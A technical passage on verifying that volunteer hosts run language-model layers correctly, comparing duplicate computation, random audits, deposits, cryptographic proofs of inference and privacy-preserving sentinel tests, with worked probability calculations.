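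Standard software settings remove some of the variation, and in Yao and colleagues' test with Qwen3-8B these settings added only 0.3 percent to the running time. However, they don't make different types of card produce the same results, so TAO still needs its tolerances. The RepOps library fixes the order of operations across different hardware, but it requires rewriting each operation and can't use the manufacturers' fastest programs. Yao and colleagues call the performance loss and engineering effort of such methods "non-trivial" but give no figure.

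A volunteer network could instead assign each check to a machine with the same card and software as the host. Even if the two machines' results don't match exactly, the check can use a much lower tolerance. When the host and the checker both used H200 cards, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect the compressed cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 7.25 when the host used an A100. But matching hardware leaves fewer machines to choose from. If only a handful of volunteers own a particular card, one person could run both the host and its checker.

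## How much do duplicate work, random audits and deposits deter cheating?

To replay a host's work, the client needs another computer that has the same blocks, and that computer often belongs to another stranger. The client must also decide how many results to check and what a host should lose if it fails a check. In this section, a stage is the group of blocks that one host runs.

### Giving a stage to two or three hosts

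In the simplest scheme, the client sends every stage to two hosts and compares their outputs, allowing for rounding differences. If the outputs disagree, the client knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. With three hosts, it can accept the result that two of them agree on.

Suppose a request passes through ten stages and 5 percent of hosts are malicious. They always collude, so two of them return the same wrong result. The chance that both hosts are malicious in at least one stage is

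$1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^{10} \approx 2.5\%$

Without duplication, the chance of a malicious host somewhere in the chain was 40 percent.

A majority vote among three hosts is more convenient but less safe. The chance that at least two are malicious is 0.725 percent per stage, or 7 percent over ten stages. They then outvote the honest host, which may get the blame. Requiring all three to agree lowers the ten-stage risk to about 0.1 percent, but a single faulty host can then block the request.

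False identities undermine all of these schemes. Suppose an attacker owns five of 100 machines and registers each under ten names. The attacker then has 50 of 145 identities, and the chance of holding both copies of at least one stage rises from 2.5 to 72 percent. Even without false names, the chance rises to 61 percent if clients choose the attacker's machines 30 percent of the time because they are fast.

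Duplication may never catch an attacker who owns several hosts. Those hosts can tell when they have received the same hidden states, so the attacker can choose to cheat only when they hold both copies. In a 2009 study of collusion in volunteer computing, Silaghi and colleagues found that their method of detecting colluders could work well in simulations where honest machines formed a majority. But in an open network, an attacker can create enough identities to eliminate that majority.

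*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes checks on Gaia, a network whose hosts each run a whole model. Only approved validators may run the checks. They send the same questions to many hosts and flag those whose answers differ from the rest. Answers from different models were 32 to 65 times as far apart as repeated answers from one model, but the test covered only three models and 20 factual questions. A host could pass by answering the test questions honestly and altering other replies.

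Duplication at least doubles the computation and the memory for key-value caches. It adds less delay because both hosts work at the same time, but the client must wait for the slower one. If a host usually takes 100 milliseconds but takes 300 one time in ten, the average wait per stage rises from 120 to 138 milliseconds. Over ten stages, that adds about 0.2 seconds to every token. The client can avoid the wait by using the first result and comparing later, but it may then use a wrong token before it notices the error.

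### Checking a random sample afterwards

Luis Sarmenta introduced random audits, which he called spot-checking, to volunteer computing in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2002). Random audits suit Petals because its clients already keep the inputs they sent to each host, in case that host disconnects. After a reply is complete, the client can pick a stage at random and replay it, so a host can't know while it works whether it will be checked.

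If clients audit 1 percent of a host's results and always detect cheating, a host that cheats on 300 requests escapes with probability

$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$

On average, a cheating host delivers 100 wrong results by the time an audit catches it. A host that alters only one important reply escapes detection 99 percent of the time. The 300 requests may also come from 300 different people, so audits protect the network only if clients share what they find and support it with signed records of the transfers.

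Auditing 1 percent of results adds at most about 1 percent to the computation and does not delay the reply. Because an audit isn't urgent, the client could run it on its own computer without trusting another volunteer. One of ten equal stages of BLOOM is about 18 GB in 8-bit format, which downloads in under 25 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The client can then run that stage slowly on an ordinary processor.

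A cheating server may be caught only after the client has acted on its wrong answer. In Sarmenta's scheme, the project discards everything a caught worker has submitted and has others redo it. This works for a scientific calculation that takes weeks, but it does not help someone who has already taken the wrong dose of a medicine. When a wrong answer could cause this kind of harm, the client should check every stage before acting on the answer.

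Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, also estimated how many errors remain after these corrections. Let $s$ be the share of saboteurs, $q$ the audit rate and $n$ the number of jobs each worker does. If the project can permanently exclude saboteurs, the share of wrong final results is at most about

$\frac{1}{qne} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$

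where $e \approx 2.718$. With 5 percent saboteurs, a 1 percent audit rate and 1,000 jobs each, this is 0.2 percent. If saboteurs can leave after $l$ jobs and return under a new name, the limit is roughly $s/(ql)$. For $l = 100$, that is 5 percent, which is no better than having no audits.

Audits and voting work better together. Sarmenta's combined method estimates how likely each result is to be correct from the number of workers who agree on it and the number of audits they have passed. It gives the job to more workers until that probability is high enough. When 20 percent of workers are saboteurs, voting alone would need more than 32 times the original work to reach one error in a million results, while the combined method needed about three times the original work in simulations. The simulations assume that each saboteur cheats at random at a fixed rate. A host that behaves well for months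 and then alters one valuable reply would do better against this method than they did.

### Deposits and bounty hunters

Excluding a host does little if it can return under a new name, so many designs also take money or credit from hosts that fail an audit. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) calculated that if the chance of catching a wrong result is $c$, a fine of at least $(1-c)/c$ times the payment makes cheating unprofitable, even if the wrong result costs nothing to produce. At a 1 percent audit rate, the fine must be 99 times the payment. A host must also have enough credit to pay the fine before it receives a job, which makes it hard for honest newcomers to join.

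The Petals proposal by Borzunov and colleagues is similar. A host deposits points as a pledge, perhaps in return for a higher price. For each request, the host publishes a hash of the input and output. Anyone who has the input can rerun the blocks, and if a trusted third party confirms an error, the person who found it receives the pledge. That person might be a suspicious client or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many hosts looking for errors. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong outputs would still get through.

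Two honest computers can publish completely different hashes because of rounding differences. The hash can prove which output the host sent, but the third party still has to compare the numbers in the outputs. The third party also needs access to the host's blocks, and everyone has to trust its judgement.

Bounties are also unlikely to eliminate cheating. Suppose a hunter spends two points to test a result and collects the 1,000-point pledge if the result is wrong. The hunter comes out ahead on average only if more than one result in 500 is wrong. Once cheating is rarer than that, hunters lose points and have a reason to stop.

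Belenkiy and colleagues propose a bounty for workers who catch a cheater by doing the same job. Without honest workers, profit-seeking ones could all return the same low-effort result, and duplication would not detect it. On a volunteer network, two hosts that secretly use the same compressed parameters could return matching results without communicating.

Taking only a percentage of the deposit also weakens the deterrent after each penalty, because the next penalty is smaller. Suppose a host deposits 1,000 points and saves two points each time it cheats. Audits catch 1 percent of its cheating, and each penalty takes 20 percent of the deposit. The expected penalty is two points, which cancels the saving. After the first penalty, however, the deposit is 800 points and the expected penalty is only 1.6, but cheating still saves two. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based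 Verifiable Inference*, estimate that this flaw would let a host increase its profit by 2.6 to 3.9 percent under VeriLLM's rules.

Taking the whole deposit closes this gap. A larger deposit can also help, and the increase needed depends on how long hosts stay. With the audit rate and penalty above and a 95 percent chance that a host stays another day, Shang and colleagues find that the deposit must be at least 3.8 percent larger. Judging from their data, only 0.5 to 1.5 percent of hosts leave per day, which would raise the required increase to between 13 and about 40 percent.

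### Using unpaid earnings as the deposit

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, hold each payment for several days instead of requiring a large initial deposit. A worker caught cheating loses all the payments it has not yet received. To keep audits unpredictable, the system publishes a random number only after it has logged a signed receipt for the finished job. It then hashes the number with the receipt and audits the job if the result is below a set limit. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the operator cannot secretly exempt a favoured worker from an audit.

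For one job, let

- $g$ be what the worker gains by cheating,
- $p$ the probability of an audit,
- $d$ the probability that an audit detects the cheating,
- $B$ the bond the worker paid on joining, and
- $E$ its unpaid earnings.

A cheating worker gains $g$ but loses $B + E$ with probability $pd$. Its expected extra profit is therefore $g - pd(B + E)$, and cheating does not pay if

$p \cdot d \cdot (B + E) \geq g$

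Let $r$ be the payment per job, $\lambda$ the number of jobs per day and $W$ the number of days before payment. A worker that has been active for at least $W$ days has unpaid earnings of $E = r\lambda W$. Lin and Zhang write the gain as $g = \gamma r$, where $\gamma$ is the share of the payment that cheating saves. If honest work is profitable, $\gamma$ is below 1, but they use 1 to be cautious. Without a bond, the number of audits per day must be at least

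$p\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{dW} = \frac{1}{0.9 \times 7} \approx 0.16$

for $d = 0.9$ and a seven-day delay. Doubling this for safety gives about 0.32 replays per worker per day, or one every three days. The number of jobs cancels out because a busier worker has more to lose. At 2,000 jobs a day, the system needs to audit only one job in 6,300.

New workers have almost nothing to lose, so the system audits them more often. It always audits the first job and requires a bond of about 11 percent of one payment. A worker doing 2,000 jobs a day would face about 21 audits before its unpaid earnings reached their normal level. These measures make changing names unprofitable, but a saboteur could still deliver a wrong answer under each new name at a cost of little more than one job's payment.

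### Why false alarms can make every audit rate unworkable

An audit can also fail an honest worker, who then loses a week's earnings. Let $f$ be the probability of this false alarm. Per job, the worker loses $pfE$ on average, which is a share $pfE/r$ of its income. Deterrence requires $pE \geq \gamma r/d$, so the share lost is at least

$\frac{\gamma f}{d}$

If honest workers will accept losing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of their income, the system can work only if $f/d \leq \varepsilon/\gamma$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 0.9$, the false-alarm rate $f$ must not exceed 0.9 percent. At 1 percent, no audit rate works, because any rate high enough to deter cheating costs honest workers more than they will accept. Changing the payment delay does not help, because putting more money at stake permits fewer audits but makes each false alarm more expensive.

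With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and the minimum number of audits, an honest worker would lose a week's earnings about once every 630 days. VeriLLM's measured false-alarm rate was 1.9 percent, about twice the rate assumed here. A second check before any penalty would reduce wrongful penalties if its errors were independent of the first check's. But if an unusual graphics card caused the false alarm, a second checker might well make the same mistake.

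Lin and Zhang assume that each worker runs a whole model on one graphics card. If ten hosts each ran a stage, each would need its own 0.32 audits a day, but every audit would cover only a tenth of the model, so the total work would be similar. The auditor would also need the hidden states that entered the stage, so the network would have to store them until payment. If the hosts shared the payment equally, each would have only a tenth as much at stake, although any one of them could alter the whole reply. The smaller stake would still deter hosts that cheat to save computation, because their savings shrink too, but it would make bribery and sabotage cheaper.

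There is no evidence yet of how well duplicate work, random audits and deposits deter real cheats. BeeNet, a live network that Lin and Zhang present as an early example, uses audits and a seven-day delay, according to its operator. All 32 of Lin and Zhang's test requests returned answers, and repeated requests with the same settings gave identical text. But Lin and Zhang did not test whether BeeNet catches cheating, and all the requests went to machines labelled as having the same type of card.

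### How VeriLLM chooses and pays its checkers

Auditors can cheat too. If most results are correct, an auditor can approve everything without running the model and will nearly always be right. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

In *VeriLLM*, the coordinator draws the host and several checkers for each stage at random from the machines that hold its blocks. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces numbers that others cannot predict but can later check with a public key. The draw does not depend on speed, so a fast machine gets no extra work. Everyone must also make a deposit to register, which makes false identities expensive.

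The checkers have to show that they did the calculation:

1. Each checker replays the stage and publishes a hash that commits it to its hidden state for the last token.
2. The coordinator then sends the checkers the host's hidden states. They compare these with their own and commit to a vote.
3. A random draw selects positions within the last hidden state. Each checker reveals its vote and its values at those positions, with proof that they match the earlier hash.

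A checker that skipped the work would not have the right values. Checking only the last token is enough to catch this, because its hidden state depends on the earlier tokens, which the checker has to process in nearly every block. But a dishonest host could give its hidden states to a colluding checker, so correct values do not prove that the checker worked independently.

In the example payments, a host whose work the checkers accept receives six points, as do the checkers who agree with the majority. Those who disagree lose two. A rejected host also loses two, but it can ask a larger group to decide. It ends up with six points if it wins and loses ten if it fails. If its chance of winning is $x$, an appeal pays when

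$6x - 10(1 - x) > -2, \quad \text{or} \quad x > \tfrac{1}{2}$

If most checkers in the network are honest, an honest host will probably win an appeal and should make one, while a dishonest host should not. This protects honest hosts from a dishonest group of checkers. It works less well when such a group approves a bad result, because the host then has no reason to appeal. A checker may ask for another round, but in the example it gets no reward for doing so. If one attacker controlled 30 percent of the machines and each stage had three checkers, there would be about an 8 percent chance that the attacker controlled the host and all the checkers in at least one stage of a ten-stage chain, leaving nobody in that stage to object.

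Recording a check on a blockchain cost about $0.0032 in VeriLLM's test. At BeeNet's published prices, the owner of a graphics card earns 5.6 cents per million output tokens, so recording a check of a 128-token reply would cost roughly 450 times what the owner earns from that reply. A network with such prices would have to check only a small sample of replies or combine many checks in one record.

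### Saboteurs and unpaid volunteers

All these calculations assume that hosts cheat to save computation. In Lin and Zhang's example, the expected penalty for altering one reply is twice the payment for it. At BeeNet's prices, that penalty is about a seven-hundredth of a cent for a 128-token reply. A worker that produces 2,000 such replies a day would have about ten cents of unpaid earnings after a week. Even a worker whose card generates 1,600 tokens per second nonstop would have only about $54 at stake after a week. Someone who wants to insert an advertisement or steal a password could easily accept that loss.

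Lin and Zhang send outside workers only jobs that clients have agreed to expose, because a worker might profit in other ways, such as selling prompts. This limits what a worker can steal, but a worker could still gain by changing an answer. A much larger deposit would deter more attackers, but it would also exclude many people with a spare graphics card.

Unpaid volunteers have no earnings to lose, but some have still cheated. SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, rewarded users only with credits that raised their place on a public ranking. Belenkiy and colleagues describe one user's modified program that returned results the official program could not reproduce, and another that did no computation and returned false results. These cases contradict Lin and Zhang's argument that unpaid volunteers have no motive to cheat.

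A network of unpaid volunteers can still use audits to find faulty machines. It can also withhold credits or priority from hosts until they have passed many checks, so that starting over under a new identity takes substantial work. This gives volunteers who value their standing a reason to stay honest, but it doesn't deter a saboteur who joined to alter one particular reply.

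## Can a host prove that it ran its layers correctly?

Replaying a host's blocks requires a machine that can run them. A proof of correct computation would let the client check the result with much less work, and would also stop a saboteur who doesn't mind losing a deposit. Such proofs build on an idea that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

### Checking a product without repeating it

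Suppose a host claims that $AB = C$ for three matrices. The checker picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If the product is right, the two are always equal. Take

$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 1)$, the checker gets $Br = (11, 15)$ and $A(Br) = (41, 93)$, but $Cr = (41, 94)$, so it detects the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both $(19, 43)$, and the checker misses the error because $r$ multiplies the column containing it by zero.

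If each entry of $r$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes at most half the time. A wider choice of numbers makes the test much stronger. Cryptographers use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ for a prime $p$, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by $p$. Let $D = AB - C$. If the product is wrong, some row $d$ of $D$ has a nonzero entry $d_j$, and the error passes only if

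$r_j = -d_j^{-1} \sum_{k \neq j} d_k r_k \pmod p$

Only one of the $p$ possible values of $r_j$ satisfies this, whatever the other entries of $r$ are. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most $1/p$, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is 69 billion for the full multiplication and 50 million for the check.

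The saving disappears when a host processes one token at a time, because the host then only multiplies a matrix by a vector, $y = Wx$. The checker can restore the saving by picking a secret vector $s$ and computing $u = sW$ once in advance. It then checks each result by comparing $sy$ with $ux$, which takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Like Activation-DiFR's random matrix, $s$ must stay secret, because a host that knew it could add any error $e$ for which $se = 0$ and still pass.

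### Why the numbers have to be exact

Rounding on ordinary graphics cards would force the checker to accept results within a tolerance, so the $1/p$ guarantee would no longer hold. Most proof systems therefore run an integer version of the model, which gives the same result on every machine.

A drawback of finite fields is that two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of $p$. A host could exploit this by replacing a value with one that differs from it by $p$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by keeping every quantity small enough relative to $p$. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches about $2^{29}$, while Sable's $p$ is about $2^{31}$.

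Exact integer arithmetic makes the model somewhat less accurate. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. On two newer Qwen3 models, scores on two standard benchmarks fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Every host in a chain would also have to use the integer version to answer requests, because the proof covers only that version.

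*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary arithmetic and proves that each operation stays within its rounding limit. Honest runs produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix products. This method suits existing software better, but a host could again make harmful changes that stay within the tolerance.

### From one product to a whole network

To check every product in a block with Freivalds' method, the client would need all the intermediate values. A proof system lets the host keep those values and send a commitment, a short value that prevents the host from changing them later.

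A common way to build a commitment is a Merkle tree. The host hashes its numbers, then hashes the hashes in groups until only one, the root, is left. It can later reveal a single number along with the hashes that connect it to the root, and the checker can confirm that the number is part of the tree. Sable commits to the weights and intermediate values this way. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the root of its weights, so a host cannot secretly substitute a compressed copy.

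Before hashing, the host encodes the numbers with an error-correcting code. If two sets of numbers differ in even one place, their encodings differ in at least half of all places, so a small random sample is enough to expose a false claim. Sable's checker samples 153 random places in each column of weights.

The sumcheck protocol then reduces checking a huge sum to checking one value. Suppose the host has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The polynomial $g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y$ takes these four values when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

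1. The host sends $s_1(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3 + 4X$. The checker confirms that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 3 + 7 = 10$.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and computes $s_1(5) = 23$. The host sends $s_2(Y) = g(5, Y) = 11 + Y$, and the checker confirms that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 11 + 12 = 23$.
3. The checker picks another random number, say 7. It now only has to test whether $g(5, 7) = s_2(7) = 18$, using the commitment.

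A host that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a line different from the correct one in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly differ at the checker's random number, which leaves the host with another false claim. In the last step, that claim contradicts the commitment. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. For a matrix product, the checker first picks random combinations of the rows and columns, much as in Freivalds' check, and the host proves the single sum that remains.

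Instead of waiting for the checker to send random numbers, the host can derive them by hashing everything it has sent so far, which makes them very hard for the host to manipulate. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, and it adds no network round trips.

Exponentials and other nonlinear functions need lookup tables, which list every permitted input with its output. The host must show that each pair it used is in the table. It combines each pair $(x, y)$ into one number, $a = x + \beta y$ with a random $\beta$, and proves that

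$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_v \frac{m_v}{Z - v}$

for a random $Z$. On the left are the pairs the host used. On the right, $v$ runs over the table and $m_v$ counts how often the host used each entry. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. The exception is a wrong pair that occurs exactly $p$ times, because its terms then add up to zero in the field. Sable makes 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens, far more than $p$, so it splits them into 103 groups.

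### What zero knowledge hides, and from whom

A proof is zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Such a proof protects the host's secrets from the checker, but it does not protect the client's text from the host, because the host needs the hidden states to run its blocks and build the proof.

In a network with open weights, the host has little to hide from the client, who knows the text and can download the model. Zero-knowledge proofs would be useful when an outsider has to settle a dispute without reading the conversation. Sable's proofs don't suit this because they reveal some intermediate values. Solberg warns that a single proof covering several clients' requests would leak each client's prompts to the others.

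### What a proof costs

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could produce proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a run of Llama-2-13B on 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100. An A100 can run a known text of that length through the model in under a second, so the proof took at least 800 times as long as the computation.

DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every token of a reply. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds, but proving is much slower, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. A 500-token reply therefore takes about three minutes to prove for GPT-2 and six for Gemma 3. By comparison, a modern graphics card can generate dozens of tokens per second or more with even the largest version of GPT-2, which has only 1.5 billion parameters. The headline speeds are reported without model sizes or hardware,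 so they are hard to compare with those of other systems.

Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, work with much larger models. FlashProve, from Anthropic and several universities and companies, handles about 110 tokens per second. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

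| System | Model | Graphics card | Text covered | Time to prove | Time to check | Cost relative to unproved inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 4 s | At least 800 times (estimate) |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | H100 | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 17–21 s per text | 72–94 times |
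| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 50 times its own software, about 90 times faster software |

FlashProve's checking times and relative cost come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the text, so its speed is less impressive than it looks. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the point where the reply ends, but its proof is 135 MiB, compared with about 19 MB for FlashProve.

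For a volunteer network, replay, where another machine repeats the work, is the more relevant comparison. Sable's own software runs the same 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, so 50 volunteers could each repeat the work using the computing time of one proof. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the client has no machine it trusts to do a replay. Few volunteers could produce a proof, because Sable needed 37 GiB of graphics memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory for this request, and even an RTX 5090 gaming card has only 32 GB of graphics memory.

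### Cheaper methods and what they miss

Several newer methods still use a commitment but check only a sample of the computation. They do not use an error-correcting code to spread errors, so a small change can fall entirely outside the sample.

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) have the host commit to the hidden states after every block. The checker then picks entries from some of the layers and recomputes them from their inputs and the model's parameters. For Llama-2-13B, this adds 0.97 percent to the host's running time, and a check takes 12 milliseconds without a graphics card. The method detected 96 percent of the attacks in their tests, compared with 83 percent for TOPLOC.

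It misses changes within its numerical tolerance and anything in a layer that the checker doesn't select. If the checker selects a layer with probability $q$ and tests $k$ random entries there, and a share $\rho$ of the entries is wrong, the chance of detection is

$q\,(1 - (1 - \rho)^k)$

With $q = 0.5$, $k = 20$ and 1 percent of the entries wrong, this is only 9 percent. A host could keep the number of wrong entries small by altering one position of a long prompt and computing the rest honestly.

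The checker is normally more likely to select the layers where errors affect the output most. When it always chose those layers and the attacker knew which ones, every attack escaped detection, but only 4 percent changed the output. With random selection, 20 percent of attacks escaped, and 11 percent of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. The commitments also depend on secret numbers from a one-time setup, and anyone who kept them could forge openings.

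LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* uses Freivalds' check directly. The checker prepares secret vectors from the public parameters. The host runs an 8-bit version of the model as usual and returns a receipt that commits it to its work. If the client challenges a token, the host reveals the intermediate values for that token, and the checker tests the matrix products exactly. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the method with LambdaClass, reports that it adds 12 to 14 percent to the host's work during generation. A routine check of Llama-3.1-70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor.

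CommitLLM cannot check attention exactly, because hosts compute it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Results from honest hosts differed by up to nine steps on the 8-bit scale, though more than 99.8 percent of values were within one step. A host could therefore hide a change of similar size in its attention results. CommitLLM also checks only the tokens that someone challenges, and routine checks cover only ten layers and a sample of the key-value cache from earlier tokens, so a wrong value elsewhere can go unnoticed.

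The third method, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), follows a path backwards through the network. The host commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random output value, recomputes it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those and does the same, until it reaches the input. Checking unconnected values would be less effective, because in the paper's experiments the differences between two models showed up mainly in late layers.

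The host's extra work takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. But the guarantee only covers a host that runs a model that behaves substantially differently from the right one. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several attempts to forge values for a different output failed, but Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. A path includes one value per layer, so it will usually miss a change to a single position in a long text. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a separate protocol for clients with access to two servers, at least one of which is honest. It narrows a disagreement down to one step, much as TAO does.

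### Joining the proofs of several hosts

In a chain, each host could prove its own stage. Let $K_i$ be a commitment to the hidden states that leave host $i$, and let $G_i$ again stand for the calculation of its blocks. The host proves that it knows hidden states $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ for which

$\text{commit}(h_{i-1}) = K_{i-1}, \qquad \text{commit}(h_i) = K_i, \qquad h_i = G_i(h_{i-1})$

The next host must use the same $K_i$ for its input. The client computes the first commitment from its own embeddings and the last from the hidden states it receives. If every proof is valid and the commitments match, the whole chain computed correctly. A missing or invalid proof shows which host is responsible, provided each host checks its input against $K_{i-1}$ before starting work.

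The key-value caches need no commitments between hosts, because each host computes its own cache from the hidden states it receives. The hosts can wait until the reply is complete and then prove all positions at once, in parallel. If Sable's proving time divided evenly, eight hosts with eight blocks each would need about 12 seconds. But each host would have to use exactly the integers that the previous host produced, so any compression between hosts would have to be part of the calculation they prove.

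*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes the closest working system. It splits Llama-2-70B into 163 parts, and neighbouring parts share a commitment. To save work, the system proves only the first part, the last part and three random parts in between. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 TB of memory, and a single wrong part in the middle would be caught only 1.9 percent of the time. Proving every part would catch such an error but require much more computation.

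The random choice must also come from outside the host. If the host derived it from its own commitments, it could keep changing them until the sample missed the part it had computed incorrectly. For GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In a volunteer network, the client could supply the random number after receiving all the commitments.

Others have built pieces of the same design. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs of individual operations into a proof for a whole model. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer and projects that proving the 12 blocks of the smallest GPT-2 would take 14 minutes. DeepProve can split the proving across several machines, which raises its speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. But nobody appears to have joined such proofs across different volunteers' hosts.

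## Can a client have privacy and verified results at once?

Many of the checks described so far show the client's text to more strangers. Suppose a request passes through three stages, one attacker runs a tenth of the hosts, and the client picks hosts at random. To guard against wrong results, the client sends each stage to three hosts instead of one. Nine machines now receive hidden states, and the attacker is more likely to own one of them:

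| Hosts per stage | Attacker receives hidden states | Attacker can change the reply undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 27% |
| Two, which must agree | 47% | 3% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 61% | 8% |
| Three, which must all agree | 61% | 0.3% |

Running more copies of a stage increases the risk that a host will read the client's text but reduces the risk of a false result, because a single host can read the text, while falsifying the stage's result takes most or all of its copies.

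Audits also reduce privacy, because an auditor needs the same hidden states that the host received. The extra exposure is small if a stranger replays one request in 100, but a client who wants every answer checked has to expose every request. In *VeriLLM*, the coordinator also stores every hidden state that passes between hosts, so whoever runs it could read every request it handles.

Noise added for privacy can also make results harder to check. Suppose the client gives each of the three copies its own noise, which shifts every hidden state by 5 percent of its length. Two honest hosts then start from inputs about 7 percent apart, so their outputs differ too. If rounding alone would cause a difference of 1 percent, a tolerance wide enough for the noise accepts much larger alterations than one set for rounding. An attacker who holds all three copies can also average them and cut the noise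 to 58 percent of its original level. Using the same noise for every copy avoids both problems, but an attacker can often reconstruct the text from even a single noisy copy.

### Tests that a host cannot recognise

Strong privacy can make checking easier. An operator who can read requests can spot the tests, answer those honestly and alter other replies. If the requests are unreadable and one in 20 is a test whose answer the client already knows, an operator who alters a tenth of all replies will spoil one test per 200 requests on average. The client then has a 95 percent chance of catching the operator within 600 requests. The operator also can't single out the one request where a false answer would benefit them. Encryption doesn't hide a request's length or timing, so the tests must resemble ordinary requests in both.

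Pal and colleagues put a test inside every request. Their first protocol, logit fingerprinting, compares logits, the scores that a model gives to every vocabulary entry before converting them into probabilities. It needs a privacy method that hides the prompt, such as homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, and works as follows:

1. In advance, a trusted party runs many random three-token sequences through the model and publishes their logits.
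2. The client picks one sequence and inserts its tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt.
3. The client sends the combined text in protected form. A protected attention mask lets the sentinels attend only to each other and the real tokens only to each other, so the sentinels don't affect the reply.
4. The provider runs the model and returns the logits for every position. The client compares the logits at the sentinels with the published ones.

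For a 100-token prompt, the sentinels add 3 percent to the computation. The client can do all the comparisons after the reply is complete, so the comparisons don't have to add a network trip for each token.

Pal and colleagues compared runs by summing the absolute differences between their logits. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9. Compressing Llama 3.2 1B to 8 bits produced a difference of at least 3,499, and a single training step on one example produced at least 471. They recommend a threshold between 15 and 20. These runs used ordinary computation, but many private methods replace the nonlinear steps with approximations. Honest results under encryption would probably differ more, so the threshold needs new measurements.

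The protocol is good at detecting a provider that runs the wrong model throughout, but not one that skips part of the work. With secret sharing, the servers can't read the numbers but can see which ones belong to which position. If they skip one of 103 positions at random, they pass with 97 percent probability because the skipped position probably isn't a sentinel. If they skip half, they still pass about one time in eight. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using the first protocol alone with secret sharing.

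Sabotage can be even simpler. If a value $x$ consists of two shares, a dishonest server can add $\delta$ to its own share:

$(x_1 + \delta) + x_2 = x + \delta$

Without other protection, the server could raise the logit of one chosen token at the last position without knowing anything about the prompt. The sentinels would reveal this only if one of them were at that position, and the chance of that is about 3 percent.

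### Marking every token

The second protocol from Pal and colleagues keeps the sentinels and also marks the real tokens. The client picks one of 100 noise patterns, and a small trained module mixes it into the embedding of every real token. After the provider returns the final hidden states, another module uses each one to predict which pattern the client picked. They calculate that if the provider skips a position, the prediction there has at most a 1 percent chance of being correct. On Llama-3.2-1B, the predictor identified the correct pattern about 99 percent of the time, and the noise didn't make the model worse at predicting text.

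An accuracy of 99 percent is too low for this purpose, because the client accepts a result only if the prediction is right at every position. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt with probability

$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$

The client could tolerate a few wrong predictions, but the provider could then skip a few tokens.

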